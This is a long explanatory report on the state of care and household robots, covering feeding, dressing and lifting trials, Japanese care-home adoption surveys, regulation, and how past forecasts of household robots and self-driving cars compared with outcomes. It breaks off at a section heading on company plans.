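The physical test was much easier than moving a patient. The mannequin weighed 15 kilograms, and 凤凰网 reports that the team had loosely secured its wrists and knees. AIREC replayed a movement recorded in simulation, so it could not react to anything. The same recording sometimes worked and sometimes failed.

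AIREC also isn't strong enough for most adults. Miller and colleagues calculate that holding a 50-kilogram person half a metre away, plus the robot's own 25-kilogram arm, takes about 375 newton-metres of torque at each shoulder, while the motors are rated at 220. They appear to count the person's full weight at each shoulder. If the two shoulders shared the weight equally, each would need (25 + 25) × 9.8 × 0.5 ≈ 245 newton-metres, which is only slightly above the motors' rating and fits better with the robot's stated payload of about 35 kilograms. Stronger motors exist, and Miller and colleagues consider the lack of safety guarantees for neural networks a more fundamental barrier. They also want touch sensors over the robot's whole body.

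Hoists can already lift heavy people, though a caregiver has to fit the sling. Miller and colleagues argue that a humanoid could use the same sensors and software for many kinds of care and could accompany someone beyond the bedroom. Those are reasons to prefer humanoids to hoists once humanoids work.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's E-BAR supports people as they move, rather than carrying them. It is a pair of motorised handlebars on a 100-kilogram wheeled base that follows a person from behind, can raise them from sitting to standing, and inflates airbags if they start to fall. MIT News' *Eldercare robot helps people sit and stand* reports that in the laboratory it helped one older volunteer bend down, reach a shelf and get over the lip of a bathtub, while an operator steered it by remote control. Its designers left out a harness because older people told them they dislike wearing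 one. E-BAR is for people who still have some strength, so it could delay the need for someone to be lifted in bed.

### Eating

The best evidence from real homes is for robots that feed people. A bite of food weighs little, the person stays seated, and the robot can back away at any moment. The University of Washington's laboratory took about a decade to go from feeding someone a marshmallow to feeding people full meals, according to the university's *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025).

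*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati et al., 2025) describes tests of a feeding robot with people who have motor impairments. The robot is an arm with a fork, mounted on a wheelchair or a hospital table. The user taps a bite on a live picture of the plate, and the software outlines the food and chooses one of seven ways to spear it. The arm then carries the bite to the user's mouth and stops if it meets more than about 1 newton of force, roughly the weight of a small apple. The user can also pause the arm in the app or press an emergency button.

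Five users and one disabled member of the research team each ate a meal in a cafeteria, office or conference room. For four of the six, the robot speared the food in about 80% or more of its attempts. It brought the bite to the right place 94% of the time for one person and every time for the others. Each bite took from one to nearly two and a half minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities, so a 30-bite meal takes at least half an hour. Problems occurred at every meal. One user fixed 88% of them alone through the app, and another fixed only 16%.

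Jonathan Ko, a Seattle patent attorney who cannot move his arms or legs, then used the robot at home for five days. He fed himself all ten planned meals with it, including pizza and chicken teriyaki, some in bed and some in his wheelchair. An occupational therapist judged that the robot moved him from "dependent" to "supervision" on a standard scale of independence. But researchers cut up his food, set up the robot and monitored its software, so the trial was far from unattended daily use.

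Other trials have been similar in size. *FEAST* (2025) describes a system that can switch between feeding, giving drinks and wiping the mouth, and that users control by web page, head gestures or buttons. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) reports that FEAST's developers consulted 21 disabled people and then ran the system for five days in homes with two disabled co-researchers. It also describes a trial in which 11 older adults gave spoken instructions to Obi, a feeding robot already on sale. In *Kiri-Spoon* (2025), four residents of a care home in Virginia compared Obi's ordinary spoon with one that folds around the food. The remaining barriers are cost, complexity and limited adaptability.

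Some disabled people control a general-purpose robot themselves. Henry Evans, who has been mute and quadriplegic since a stroke in 2002, has used Stretch, a slim wheeled robot with one arm made by the American company Hello Robot, in his home. He steers it with small head movements to do things such as scratch an itch or feed himself. Evans wrote that for severely disabled people "robots are the best hope for significant independence".

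Evans's method avoids two problems that other robots have. The person being touched controls every movement, so the robot does not have to guess whether they consent. The operator is also the customer, so nobody has to pay a remote worker's wage. The method suits people who think clearly but have little control over their bodies, so someone with advanced dementia could not use it.

### Dressing, bathing and the toilet

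To dress someone, a robot must pull cloth, which is hard to simulate, over an arm that bends and moves. The robot usually holds one sleeve and draws it from hand to shoulder. *Bimanual Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) found that a single robot arm often fails with tight clothes and proposed using two. Its method assumes that the person keeps still, which the paper acknowledges may not hold for old people.

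Bathing adds the difficulty of wet, slippery skin. In *RABBIT*, Madan, Valdez and colleagues (2024) used a thermal camera and an ordinary one to tell dry, soapy and wet skin apart, so that their robot could wash, rinse and dry in the right places. In *SkinGrip*, Liu, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2024) built a soft gripper that senses the limb before touching it. The table compares these two trials with three of dressing, the smallest of which was *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025).

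| Trial | Task | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hybrid Control Strategies* | Sleeve | 2 healthy people from the research group | Simplified sequence; the user put the garment in the gripper |
| *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) | Sleeve, moving arm | 12 people aged 21 to 39, 22 trials each | Robot stopped if force passed 18 newtons |
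| *Dressing in Motion* (2026) | Sleeve, moving arm | Seated volunteers, 252 trials | 89% success |
| *SkinGrip* | Washing limbs | 12 people, 96 trials | Cleaned 88.8% on arms, 81.4% on legs |
| *RABBIT* | Washing, rinsing, drying | 12 people, 1 with severe mobility limitations | Effective and comfortable, by the team's account |

A robot that gets one sleeve on 89% of the time would get both sleeves of a shirt on about 79% of the time, and that doesn't include doing up the buttons. Most of the known participants were healthy, and in the trial with people aged 21 to 39, most had tired arms by the end. An 85-year-old with a painful shoulder would find the same session much harder, and a force of 18 newtons, about the weight of 1.8 kilograms, may be too much for their shoulder.

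Using the toilet is the care activity with the least evidence on whether robots can help. The helper must move the person on and off the toilet, undress them, wipe them and dress them again, in a small room, at a time when people most want privacy. The Japanese government programme that funds AIREC aims for a robot that can change a diaper by 2030.

### Japan's targets and what its care homes bought

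Japan has stronger reasons than any other large country to want care robots. People aged 65 and over made up 29.6% of its population in September 2026. The health ministry estimates that Japan will need 2.72 million care workers in 2040, up from about 2.15 million in 2022. The care workforce shrank in 2023 for the first time since long-term care insurance began in 2000, and 凤凰网 reports that it grew by only 487 people in 2024.

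Japan's government aims to have 10 million robots across the economy, including nursing, by 2040, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Noetra powers Japan's ambitious march toward a robot workforce*. It also pays part of the price of care devices, normally up to 300,000 yen each but up to 1 million yen for machines that help with lifting or bathing, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026).

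Care homes in Japan are much more likely to use bed sensors than equipment for moving residents. The Care Work Foundation, a Japanese public body, surveyed 8,955 care providers in October 2025. Among residential facilities, 66.7% used bed sensors every day and 9.1% used transfer aids. The table shows the results of a separate survey that Japan's health ministry ran that autumn, to which 35% of the providers it contacted replied.

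| Type of device | Residential facilities that have it | Adopters that had stopped using it | Average price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 47.2% | 1.8% | ¥254,000 |
| Bathing | 26.2% | 2.7% | ¥3,318,000 |
| Transfer | 15.8% | 18.7% | ¥570,000 |
| Walking and moving about | 4.4% | 11.8% | ¥518,000 |
| Communication | 2.9% | 18.8% | ¥394,000 |
| Toileting | 2.2% | 12.8% | ¥418,000 |

The two surveys are more consistent than they seem. If 15.8% of facilities have a transfer aid, about 80% of those still use it, and about 82% of users do so nearly every day, then roughly 10% of facilities use one nearly every day. Few of these devices are robots in the sense that AIREC is. The transfer category includes powered suits that support a caregiver's back and machines that a caregiver operates.

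Bathing machines cost the most, yet almost nobody abandons them, so price doesn't explain the pattern. A bathing machine stays in the bathroom and serves one resident after another, while staff have to take a transfer aid to each bedside. Among adopters of transfer aids, 84% said the devices had reduced the strain on staff, but only 39% said they had made the work more efficient, compared with 67% of adopters of monitoring devices.

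In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes fieldwork in a Japanese care home that tried out three robots. The machines created new work for staff, who had to move, clean and supervise them. Staff soon gave up on Hug, a lifting device, because wheeling it from room to room took time away from residents and it suited only a few of them. Pepper, a small humanoid, was supposed to lead exercise sessions, but residents joined in only when a care worker stood beside it and copied its movements. Staff also had to watch over PARO, a robotic seal.

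A study of many Japanese nursing homes reached a more favourable result. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), by the economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka, found that homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses, mainly on flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff. Because homes that want robots may differ from others in other ways, the study used differences in subsidies between prefectures to isolate the robots' effect. In a later study, the same economists also linked adoption to less use of physical restraints and fewer pressure sores.

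These findings don't contradict Wright's. The economists counted monitoring devices as robots, and in their later study these had the strongest link with employment. Wright watched machines that staff had to bring to a resident. A sensor that reports whether someone has got out of bed saves staff a walk to check, whereas fetching a lifting machine may add one. In the ministry's survey, 36% of facilities with monitoring devices had cut back their regular night rounds, but only 3% had cut the number of night staff. These devices seem to make understaffed work more bearable without replacing the workers.

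Newer Japanese trials also tend to keep robots away from residents' bodies. 서 (2026), in *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은[르포]*, describes a robot that folds T-shirts. Its developers intend it for work that care staff need not do themselves. In a trial at a Nagoya hospital, a wheeled humanoid carried dishes on a tray (Udinmwen, 2026, *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040*). The start-up Donut Robotics has been testing humanoids with the care-home operator Charm Care since July, according to a company press release, APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026). Charm Care is investing 300 million yen in the start-up. If such robots learn to do laundry and carry trays reliably, they could free more staff time than a lifting machine.

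### China's pilot programme

In June 2025 China's industry and civil affairs ministries launched a pilot programme for elder-care robots that runs until 2027. Participating companies must test their robots in real use for at least six months, and makers of household robots must place them in at least 200 homes. If the ministries publish how often the robots work and how many families still use them at the end, the programme will be a far larger test than any of the feeding or dressing trials.

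Chinese makers already advertise robots for the whole range of hands-on care. 凤凰网 describes a humanoid series from a Shenzhen company meant to help disabled old people use the toilet, wash, eat, get dressed, walk and move between bed and chair. It reports that similar products on trial in care homes and community centres spare staff repeated lifting and reduce pressure sores and falls. It gives no numbers for these benefits, and most of the early promises for lifting machines in Japan were similar.

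### Companions

A companion robot has a much easier physical job, because it doesn't need to support, move or clean anyone. PARO is a furry robotic seal that moves and makes sounds when someone strokes it. In the largest trial, published in 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues followed 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. Some received PARO, some an identical seal with its robotic functions switched off, and some usual care. PARO improved mood and reduced agitation compared with usual care. Its only advantage over the switched-off seal was that people were more engaged, so much of the benefit may come from having something soft to hold.

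ElliQ, a talking tabletop device, starts conversations with older people who live alone and reminds them to take medicine or exercise. New York State's Office for the Aging gave it to more than 800 people and reported that 95% felt less lonely. There was no comparison group, and people who accept a talking device may be those most likely to enjoy one. In October 2026, the Japanese manufacturer Kawasaki Heavy Industries presented a prototype of a dog-shaped robot for old people at home, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Kawasaki Heavy unveils dog-shaped robot for elderly* (2026). Japanese care providers have shown little interest in talking robots so far, and only 1.0% of those in the Care Work Foundation's survey used one every day.

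We can learn little about physical care from the benefits or failures of these devices, because a robot can improve someone's mood without being able to help them out of bed.

### Rules and liability

A robot arm sold to hand people towels is a consumer product, but the same arm sold to feed people with paralysis may legally be a medical device, because the United States and the European Union both classify devices by the maker's stated purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration puts simple aids for eating or dressing in its lowest risk class, and electric patient lifts and PARO in the middle one. A general-purpose humanoid that both does the laundry and lifts its owner fits these categories badly, so makers have a reason to advertise only the laundry.

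Robots that learn are also harder to approve, because a control policy that improves with use is no longer the one regulators examined. The Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI devices seek advance approval for planned updates, but this suits scheduled software releases better than a robot that keeps adjusting to one patient.

If a robot drops someone, the injured person might sue the maker, the care home, the company that supplied the remote operator, or the relative who switched it on. From December 9, 2026, a new EU directive extends strict product liability to software. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court may presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive should make claims against makers easier, but it won't settle cases in which the robot worked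 as designed and a care home used it on someone too heavy for it.

### Do people want a robot's help?

In 2017, 59% of Americans surveyed by the Pew Research Center said they would not want a robot caregiver for themselves or a family member. That survey is old, and it asked people of all ages to imagine a machine none of them had used. People who have tried a particular device tend to judge that device rather than the general idea. In *A Data-Driven Approach to Positioning Grab Bars in the Sagittal Plane* (2023), a small study by the group that built E-BAR, six of eight older people said a handlebar made standing up easier, and 56% of respondents said they would consider a robotic one at home.

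The strongest arguments for care robots come from disabled people who depend on others for everything. One of the two disabled researchers on the Washington feeding project, who died before the home trial began, had long let only his mother feed him. He wanted a robot because "it would be me feeding me". Several users in the project's trials felt more independent and in control with the robot than with a caregiver, but one man who already had his own way of eating saw little use in it for himself. How much a robot helps depends on what the person can already do and who would otherwise help them.

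Critics worry that people cared for by robots would lose human contact. 凤凰网 links long-term lack of touch in old people to loneliness and cognitive decline, and questions whether a mechanical arm can reproduce the experience of being held. It also argues that once machines do every task a manager can measure, the remaining human work, such as conversation and comfort, becomes hard to justify in a budget. Japanese care homes that adopted robots employed more people, which is some evidence against this fear, but those robots mostly monitored residents and did little of the physical work. A machine that could lift, wash and feed people would put much more pressure on jobs.

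Emotional reactions to the first hands-on robots also vary. In *Testing Japan's Airec AI caregiving robot*, Mendelson describes lying on a bed while AIREC said "I am going to scan you now" and then rolled her onto her side. She raises questions about dignity and human touch. Shigeki Sugano, who leads the AIREC project, wants such robots, but he told ABS-CBN in *Aging Japan turns to AI robots to care for older people* that the technology is still premature for physically supporting people.

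In *How concerned should we be about 'carebots'?*, Emmer De Albuquerque Green asks readers to imagine one humanoid that cooks, cleans, makes conversation and helps with personal hygiene. In practice, people may want a robot for some of these tasks and not others. One person might gladly accept a robot's help with eating but refuse it in the shower, while another might prefer a robot to a stranger in the bathroom but want a person at dinner. They can only refuse the robot if there are enough human caregivers to help them instead.

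## How have past forecasts of household robots turned out?

Forecasters have usually expected housework robots too early, by a few years in recent cases and by decades in older ones. Many AI researchers made the opposite mistake about mathematics, expecting machines to take far longer than they did.

### Sixty years of dates

In *The Shape of Automation* (1965), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to be capable of any human work within twenty years, which would include housework. Hans Moravec made a more modest prediction in "Rise of the Robots", a 1999 article in *Scientific American*, that by 2010 robots as big as people but about as clever as lizards would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage.

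In *A Robot in Every Home* (2007), Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates cited two dates from others but gave none of his own. South Korea's information ministry hoped to put a robot in every home by 2013, and the Japanese Robot Association predicted that the personal robot market would be worth more than $50 billion a year by 2025.

Robot makers have since given much nearer dates. In January 2025 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would probably build several thousand Optimus robots that year. Adcock announced in February that Figure would start "alpha testing" in homes in 2025. In March, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, planned to have NEO in at least a few hundred homes by the end of the year.

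| Forecast | Target | Milestone meant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon: machines can do any human work | 1985 | All four | Missed |
| Moravec: one robot does four household jobs | 2010 | Unattended daily use | Missed |
| South Korea: a robot in every home | 2013 | Unattended daily use, type of robot unclear | Missed |
| Japanese Robot Association: $50 billion a year | 2025 | None, since it measures sales | About $10 billion for cleaning robots and mowers |
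| Musk: several thousand Optimus robots | 2025 | None, since the robots were for factories | Missed |
| Adcock: alpha tests in homes | 2025 | At most, success in unseen homes | Depends on what counts as a test |
| Børnich: NEO in a few hundred homes | 2025 | Daily use, with staff helping | Missed; production robots went to 1X's staff in April 2026 |
| 1X: priority customers receive NEO | 2026 | Daily use, with staff helping | Unclear in early December |

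Moravec's forecast is the easiest of the older ones to check, because he named four specific chores. Robot vacuums are now common, and wheeled robots deliver food in several cities. But Rivière and Denain found no robot that had taken out the trash from start to finish by February 2026, and no company sells a single robot that does all four chores without an operator.

### When would a robot fold laundry?

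Surveys give a better record than the predictions of famous individuals, because the organisers choose the questions and publish the answers before anyone knows who is right. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. They contacted 1,634 researchers in mid-2016, and 352 responded. Thirty of them estimated when a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 5.6 years, or by early 2022.

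No robot had met that standard by December 2026. In the clips from Figure's 30 homes, the humanoid took more than five minutes to fold four towels, and it finished 62% of its towel attempts. A shop employee folds a shirt, which is harder to fold than a towel, in well under half a minute.

Another team asked about laundry in 2019. One set of results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) includes answers from only three people, who expected even odds in two, five and ten years respectively. The middle answer pointed to 2024. AI Impacts also warns in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that the 2019 team reworded or altered many of the questions.

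The original survey ran again in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 round gave at least an even chance that machines could do laundry within ten years. The forecast date for laundry was earlier than in the 2022 round, as were the dates for most tasks. But of the 18 tasks compared with 2016, 15 had later dates. The laundry date almost had to move later, because the 2016 date had already passed and anyone who thought machines still couldn't do laundry had to choose a new one.

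So forecasts in both 2016 and 2019 put robots that do laundry about five years away. *How We're Predicting AI*, a study of many forecasts of human-level AI, similarly found that forecasters tended to put it 15 to 25 years in the future, whenever they were writing. Experts were no more consistent than non-experts.

The wording of the later surveys also makes the laundry question hard to score. They counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year "if they chose to", but nobody can observe what a laboratory could have done if it had tried. Still, several well-funded companies have chosen to work on folding laundry, so their results are good evidence that doing it at a shop employee's speed was not feasible in 2022.

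### Mistakes in the other direction

The 2016 researchers were far too slow about mathematics. The table gives the dates at which their combined forecast reached even odds.

| Milestone in the 2016 survey | Even odds by | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | Early 2022 | Not reached |
| Assemble any LEGO set, without specialised hardware | Late 2024 | No robot has shown this |
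| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | Early 2028 | Not yet due; a humanoid has beaten the human record over 100 metres |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems without help | Late 2059 | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI, November 2026 |

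The researchers expected a robot to fold laundry nearly 38 years before AI could do publishable mathematics. The mathematics test in the last row is strict, because the machine must come up with the theorems as well as prove them, and must work alone. Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof doesn't quite meet the test, but the forecast of 2059 now looks decades too late.

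Even in October 2023, after ChatGPT's release, researchers misjudged this order. In a new survey question, Grace and colleagues asked them when AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without human help. The date by which researchers saw a 50% chance of this was after 2047, later than their date for AI installing the electrical wiring in a new house. Three years after the survey, the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, had a proof, and robots were still struggling to load plates into a rack.

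People have also underestimated how quickly robots would progress. Holson expected his first list of household challenges to take years, and Physical Intelligence completed most of them within months, though only in laboratory demonstrations.

### Brooks's list of 2018

Brooks, who co-founded the Roomba maker iRobot, has kept the most detailed public record of robot forecasts. His *My Dated Predictions* (2018) covers self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He wrote it to counter what he saw as hype, and it opens with the observation that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first demonstrations. He promised to score the predictions every New Year's Day until 2050.

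Most entries give a date before which something will not happen, and some also give a date by which it will. The table lists the robotics and AI entries about what machines can do, with scores from Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) and the review before it.

| Capability | Brooks's forecast | Brooks's scoring by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands, generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open; progress on jointed hands very slow |
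| Getting around almost any US home, with steps and clutter | Laboratory demonstration not before 2026, expensive product not before 2030, affordable one not before 2035 | No demonstration yet |
| Physical help for old people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet | Not before 2028 | Correct, scored early |
| Carrying a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Laboratory demonstration not before 2025, in use not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration; 2028 date correct, scored early |
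| Conversation with long-term memory and no obvious repeated patterns | Laboratory demonstration not before 2023, in use by 2025 | Too optimistic |
| AI with a continuing existence, like a mouse's | Not before 2030 | Open |
| Robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |
| Robot that understands its own existence as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

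Brooks's remaining predictions in this group are about what researchers, journalists and investors would think. He expected them to find a "next big thing" beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027. He counts this as correct because language models arrived in 2023, though he admits he had no idea that language models would be the next big thing.

Brooks's yearly comments on home navigation describe little change. In January 2025 he thought a laboratory demonstration might come within a few years, because several home-robot start-ups had just raised large sums. A year later, he knew of no suitable home robot that could cross a cluttered home and manage a single step. Amazon's Astro and the Matic vacuum navigated well, but only on flat floors. In July 2026 he complained that the homes in videos of humanoid robots were film sets with wide walkways and nobody around. Figure's test in 30 rented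 homes two months later partly addresses that complaint, although none of its three chores required climbing stairs.

Brooks also declared his elder-care forecast correct in July, eighteen months early, because no robot could do even one of the tasks repeatedly. He had hoped in 2018 that an ageing population would prompt governments to fund the basic research, but he writes that this did not happen. AIREC's lift of a light mannequin in November doesn't count against the forecast, since the same recorded movement sometimes failed. The University of Washington's feeding robot, which worked for five days in a user's home, is a better counterexample, but it does only one task, and Brooks's forecast was about a robot that does several.

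Brooks's scoring favours him in one respect, because "not before 2028" counts as correct whether the robot arrives in 2028 or never. A forecaster who wrote "not before" for every prediction would rarely be wrong during a slow decade. Brooks knew this and considered a separate colour for forecasts he had scored as correct but whose events still hadn't happened years later, as he explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021). In his first review, *Predictions Scorecard*, he had joked that with no mistakes so far, his record could only get worse.

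Entries with both an earliest and a latest date are a proper test of his forecasts, and the results are mixed. The next big thing in AI arrived within the window he gave, but he also expected tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, which will not happen. He scores his own forecasts, and a more generous judge might have passed the conversation entry that he failed, because chatbots that remembered earlier conversations were in wide use by 2025.

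Several of Brooks's 2018 forecasts turned out to be too optimistic, though many readers thought them pessimistic at the time. Outside robotics, he wrote that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and some people told him he was obviously wrong. The share in 2025 was below 8.5%.

Brooks has also underestimated a physical technology, failing to foresee how quickly launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would increase. When he made his list, the rocket had launched 46 times in eight years. Eight years later the total was 582, which he calls a very high growth rate for a complex technology.

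### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for a robot that must work unattended among people who haven't been trained to behave around it. A decade ago, executives were confident that they would arrive soon. In December 2015, Musk expected full autonomy in about two years. In August 2016, Ford announced plans to have a car without a steering wheel in ride-hailing services by 2021. A month later, John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years.

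Brooks saved a list of such forecasts on March 27, 2017. By January 2021, 12 of its 21 forecasts had passed their dates without coming true. By January 2026, 18 of the 20 forecasts in a version of the list had come due, and according to Brooks, none had come true.

Later forecasts weren't necessarily better. In April 2019 Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020, but there were none by the end of that year. Tesla launched a service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front seat. In October Musk promised 500 cars there by the end of the year, then in November said the fleet would double instead, which would have made about 60.

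Waymo did better than its rivals by expanding slowly. It opened a driverless service to the public in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, in October 2020. By August 2025 it had roughly 1,800 cars in five cities, and by September 2026 it served 11 cities. A version of the 2016 forecasts came true within five years, but only in one quiet suburb, with remote staff watching. The executives' larger mistake was overestimating how quickly a service that worked in one place would spread to others.

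Sceptics made mistakes as well. Brooks did not expect a driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up points in a major US city before 2032. He concedes that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like one about eight years before that, but he doesn't count it because people still help the cars. He lists customer-service agents, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who come to shut a door that a passenger left open.

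Passengers in a driverless car ride without a driver, but the company still has to pay the people who help the car remotely. Household robots that need remote help would have the same expense. A robot that needs a remote operator's help once a week would satisfy most families, but one that needs it half the time would cost too much.

The comparison between cars and household robots has limits. A car has three main controls (steering, power and brakes), while a humanoid has around 80 joints, according to Brooks. Cars also had roads, lane markings and traffic rules, and homes have no equivalent. But household robots can start with harmless chores such as folding towels.

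### How the mistakes happen

Many forecasters treat a demonstration as almost a product. In 2019 a large American carmaker and a humanoid company filmed a robot getting out of a van and carrying a package to a front door. The pavement was wide, with a single scooter in the way, and the house had three steps. Brooks thinks that in the seven years since, robots have come little closer to making even this delivery outside a demonstration.

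Brooks thinks people confuse the speeds of research, software adoption and hardware adoption, which differ greatly. He estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes another twenty years or more to spread widely, even though copies cost nothing. Linux, the free operating system, dates from 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Hardware takes longer because someone has to build factories, supply chains and repair services. Brooks first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, 39 years before Waymo reached its eleventh city.

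People also judge machines as they would judge other people. Someone who can fold a shirt neatly can almost certainly make a bed, so people who see a film of a robot folding a shirt tend to assume it can do much more. Brooks argues that observers routinely overestimate an AI system's general ability after watching it perform one task, and that a human-shaped body makes this worse by suggesting that the robot can do whatever a human can.

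Vague wording makes a failed forecast harder to disprove. The "robot" in South Korea's forecast could have meant a vacuum cleaner or a butler, and Figure's "alpha testing" could have meant a trial in an employee's kitchen. The meaning of "self-driving" widened to include cars with remote helpers, and Brooks expects "humanoid" to widen in the same way to include machines with wheels and grippers. Chinese media have already introduced a wheeled robot, GigaAI's SeeLight S1, as a humanoid.

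Single-purpose machines can make an old forecast look partly right. Brooks's former company has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. Someone could fairly count these as progress towards Gates's title, because he expected the new machines to be so specialised that people might not even call them robots. But Moravec was describing one machine that does several jobs, so robot vacuums don't count towards his forecast.

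The forecasters who get the most attention are often selling something. A near date can attract investors and customers whether or not the company meets it, and Brooks believes that Musk's forecasts helped Tesla's share price even though they proved wrong. But at an industry event in late 2025, several founders of robot companies tried to lower expectations. Kaan Dogrusoz, chief executive of Weave Robotics, compared humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s, a good idea that came before the technology was ready. Sceptics, including Brooks, can have a commercial interest too.

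Brooks did not accept the Covid pandemic as an excuse for missed forecasts, though forecasters often blame unexpected events when they miss a date. He argues that part of a forecaster's job is to allow for such surprises, including technology that proves harder than its makers expected or that customers don't want.

### How much should anyone discount a new forecast?

None of the household robots in these forecasts has arrived, so the forecasts' errors are still growing. Simon allowed 20 years and 61 have passed, a factor of three. The factor is about 2.5 for Moravec's forecast and about 1.9 for the laundry question. Multiplying every forecast by two or three could therefore still give dates that are too early.

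But people remember these forecasts partly because they failed. A collection of famous misses will always suggest a large discount, because it leaves out forecasts that came true without much notice and those that put progress too late. For research mathematics, the same calculation gives a factor of at most about a quarter.

A single missed date is also weak evidence against a survey's median forecast. The researchers gave the laundry milestone an even chance of arriving by early 2022, and therefore an even chance of arriving later. If forecasters are well calibrated, half of their milestones should arrive after the median date.

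Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 survey as a whole, not just its misses. The researchers' median forecasts implied that nine of the narrow milestones would have happened by March 2023, and Levermore counted ten. Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to everything gives 0.25.

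| Version of the 2016 forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
| Every milestone 1.5 times further away | 0.26 |
| Every milestone 1.5 times closer | 0.29 |

A general discount would therefore have made the forecasts less accurate. Scott Alexander joked in *Through a Glass Darkly* that nobody predicted the AI revolution except the 352 experts who were asked. That gives the experts too much credit, since a score of 0.21 is only a little better than answering 50% every time, and Levermore wrote before AI beat their dates for mathematics. But the survey as a whole did not tend to expect AI too early, although the physical milestones whose forecast dates have passed, laundry and LEGO, missed those dates.

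The list that Brooks saved in 2017 is stronger evidence for discounting forecasts, because he fixed it before most of the outcomes were known. If the 18 forecasts that came due had been independent, each with an even chance of coming true, all of them would have failed about once in 262,000 tries. But they are far from independent, because one shared mistake, underestimating rare situations on the road, could have made them all fail. The list shows that companies' forecasts for self-driving cars were badly overconfident, but it covers only one industry's failure and is much weaker evidence of how late a household robot will be.

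Forecasts of laboratory demonstrations have missed in both directions, with Holson's too late and the laundry survey's too early. In the first table, every dated forecast of unattended use in ordinary homes that has come due was too early. A company's delivery date therefore deserves much more distrust than a researcher's guess about when a robot will first manage a new chore. A precise multiplier for correcting forecasts would require many forecasts of each kind, collected before anyone knew the results.

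Forecasts with short horizons and exact measures are more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a survey's forecasts with the results on five benchmarks related to AI research, and the median forecast was mostly on target. Forecasts about household robots would be just as easy to score if they specified a success rate, a list of chores, and testing in homes new to the robot. None of the household forecasts from before 2026 in these tables specified all three.

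## When do people now expect a capable household robot, and why?

Recent forecasts for a capable household robot range from 2026 to after 2036. Much of the spread comes from forecasters using different milestones. A company can sell a robot years before the robot can run a home alone, and physical care is harder still.

The table sorts the main forecasts by what they predict. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article, reports the forecasts of Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave his forecast to Patel in a September 2025 podcast, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the Morgan Stanley analyst Adam Jonas. The rest are Brooks's forecasts and the October 2025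 medians from the forecasting site Metaculus (2024).

| What should happen | Whose forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids match human ability | Huang | 2026 |
| Tesla sells Optimus to the public | Musk | Possibly by the end of 2027 |
| US consumers can get a Tesla robot | Metaculus, 161 forecasters | May 2029 |
| A robot runs a household alone | Levine | 2030 |
| A reliable, general household robot exists | Metaculus, 53 forecasters | August 2032 |
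| A general-purpose humanoid does household chores | Jonas | About 2035 |
| Robot hands in real use come close to human ones | Brooks | After 2036 |
| A robot changes a diaper | Metaculus, 18 forecasters | July 2041 |

The three forecasts of a robot that does a household's chores fall between 2030 and 2035, a much narrower range than that of all the forecasts in the table. Huang's forecast has less than a month left to come true, and it almost certainly won't, because the best robots still fail 44% of their attempts at three chores in unfamiliar homes.

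### What the companies plan

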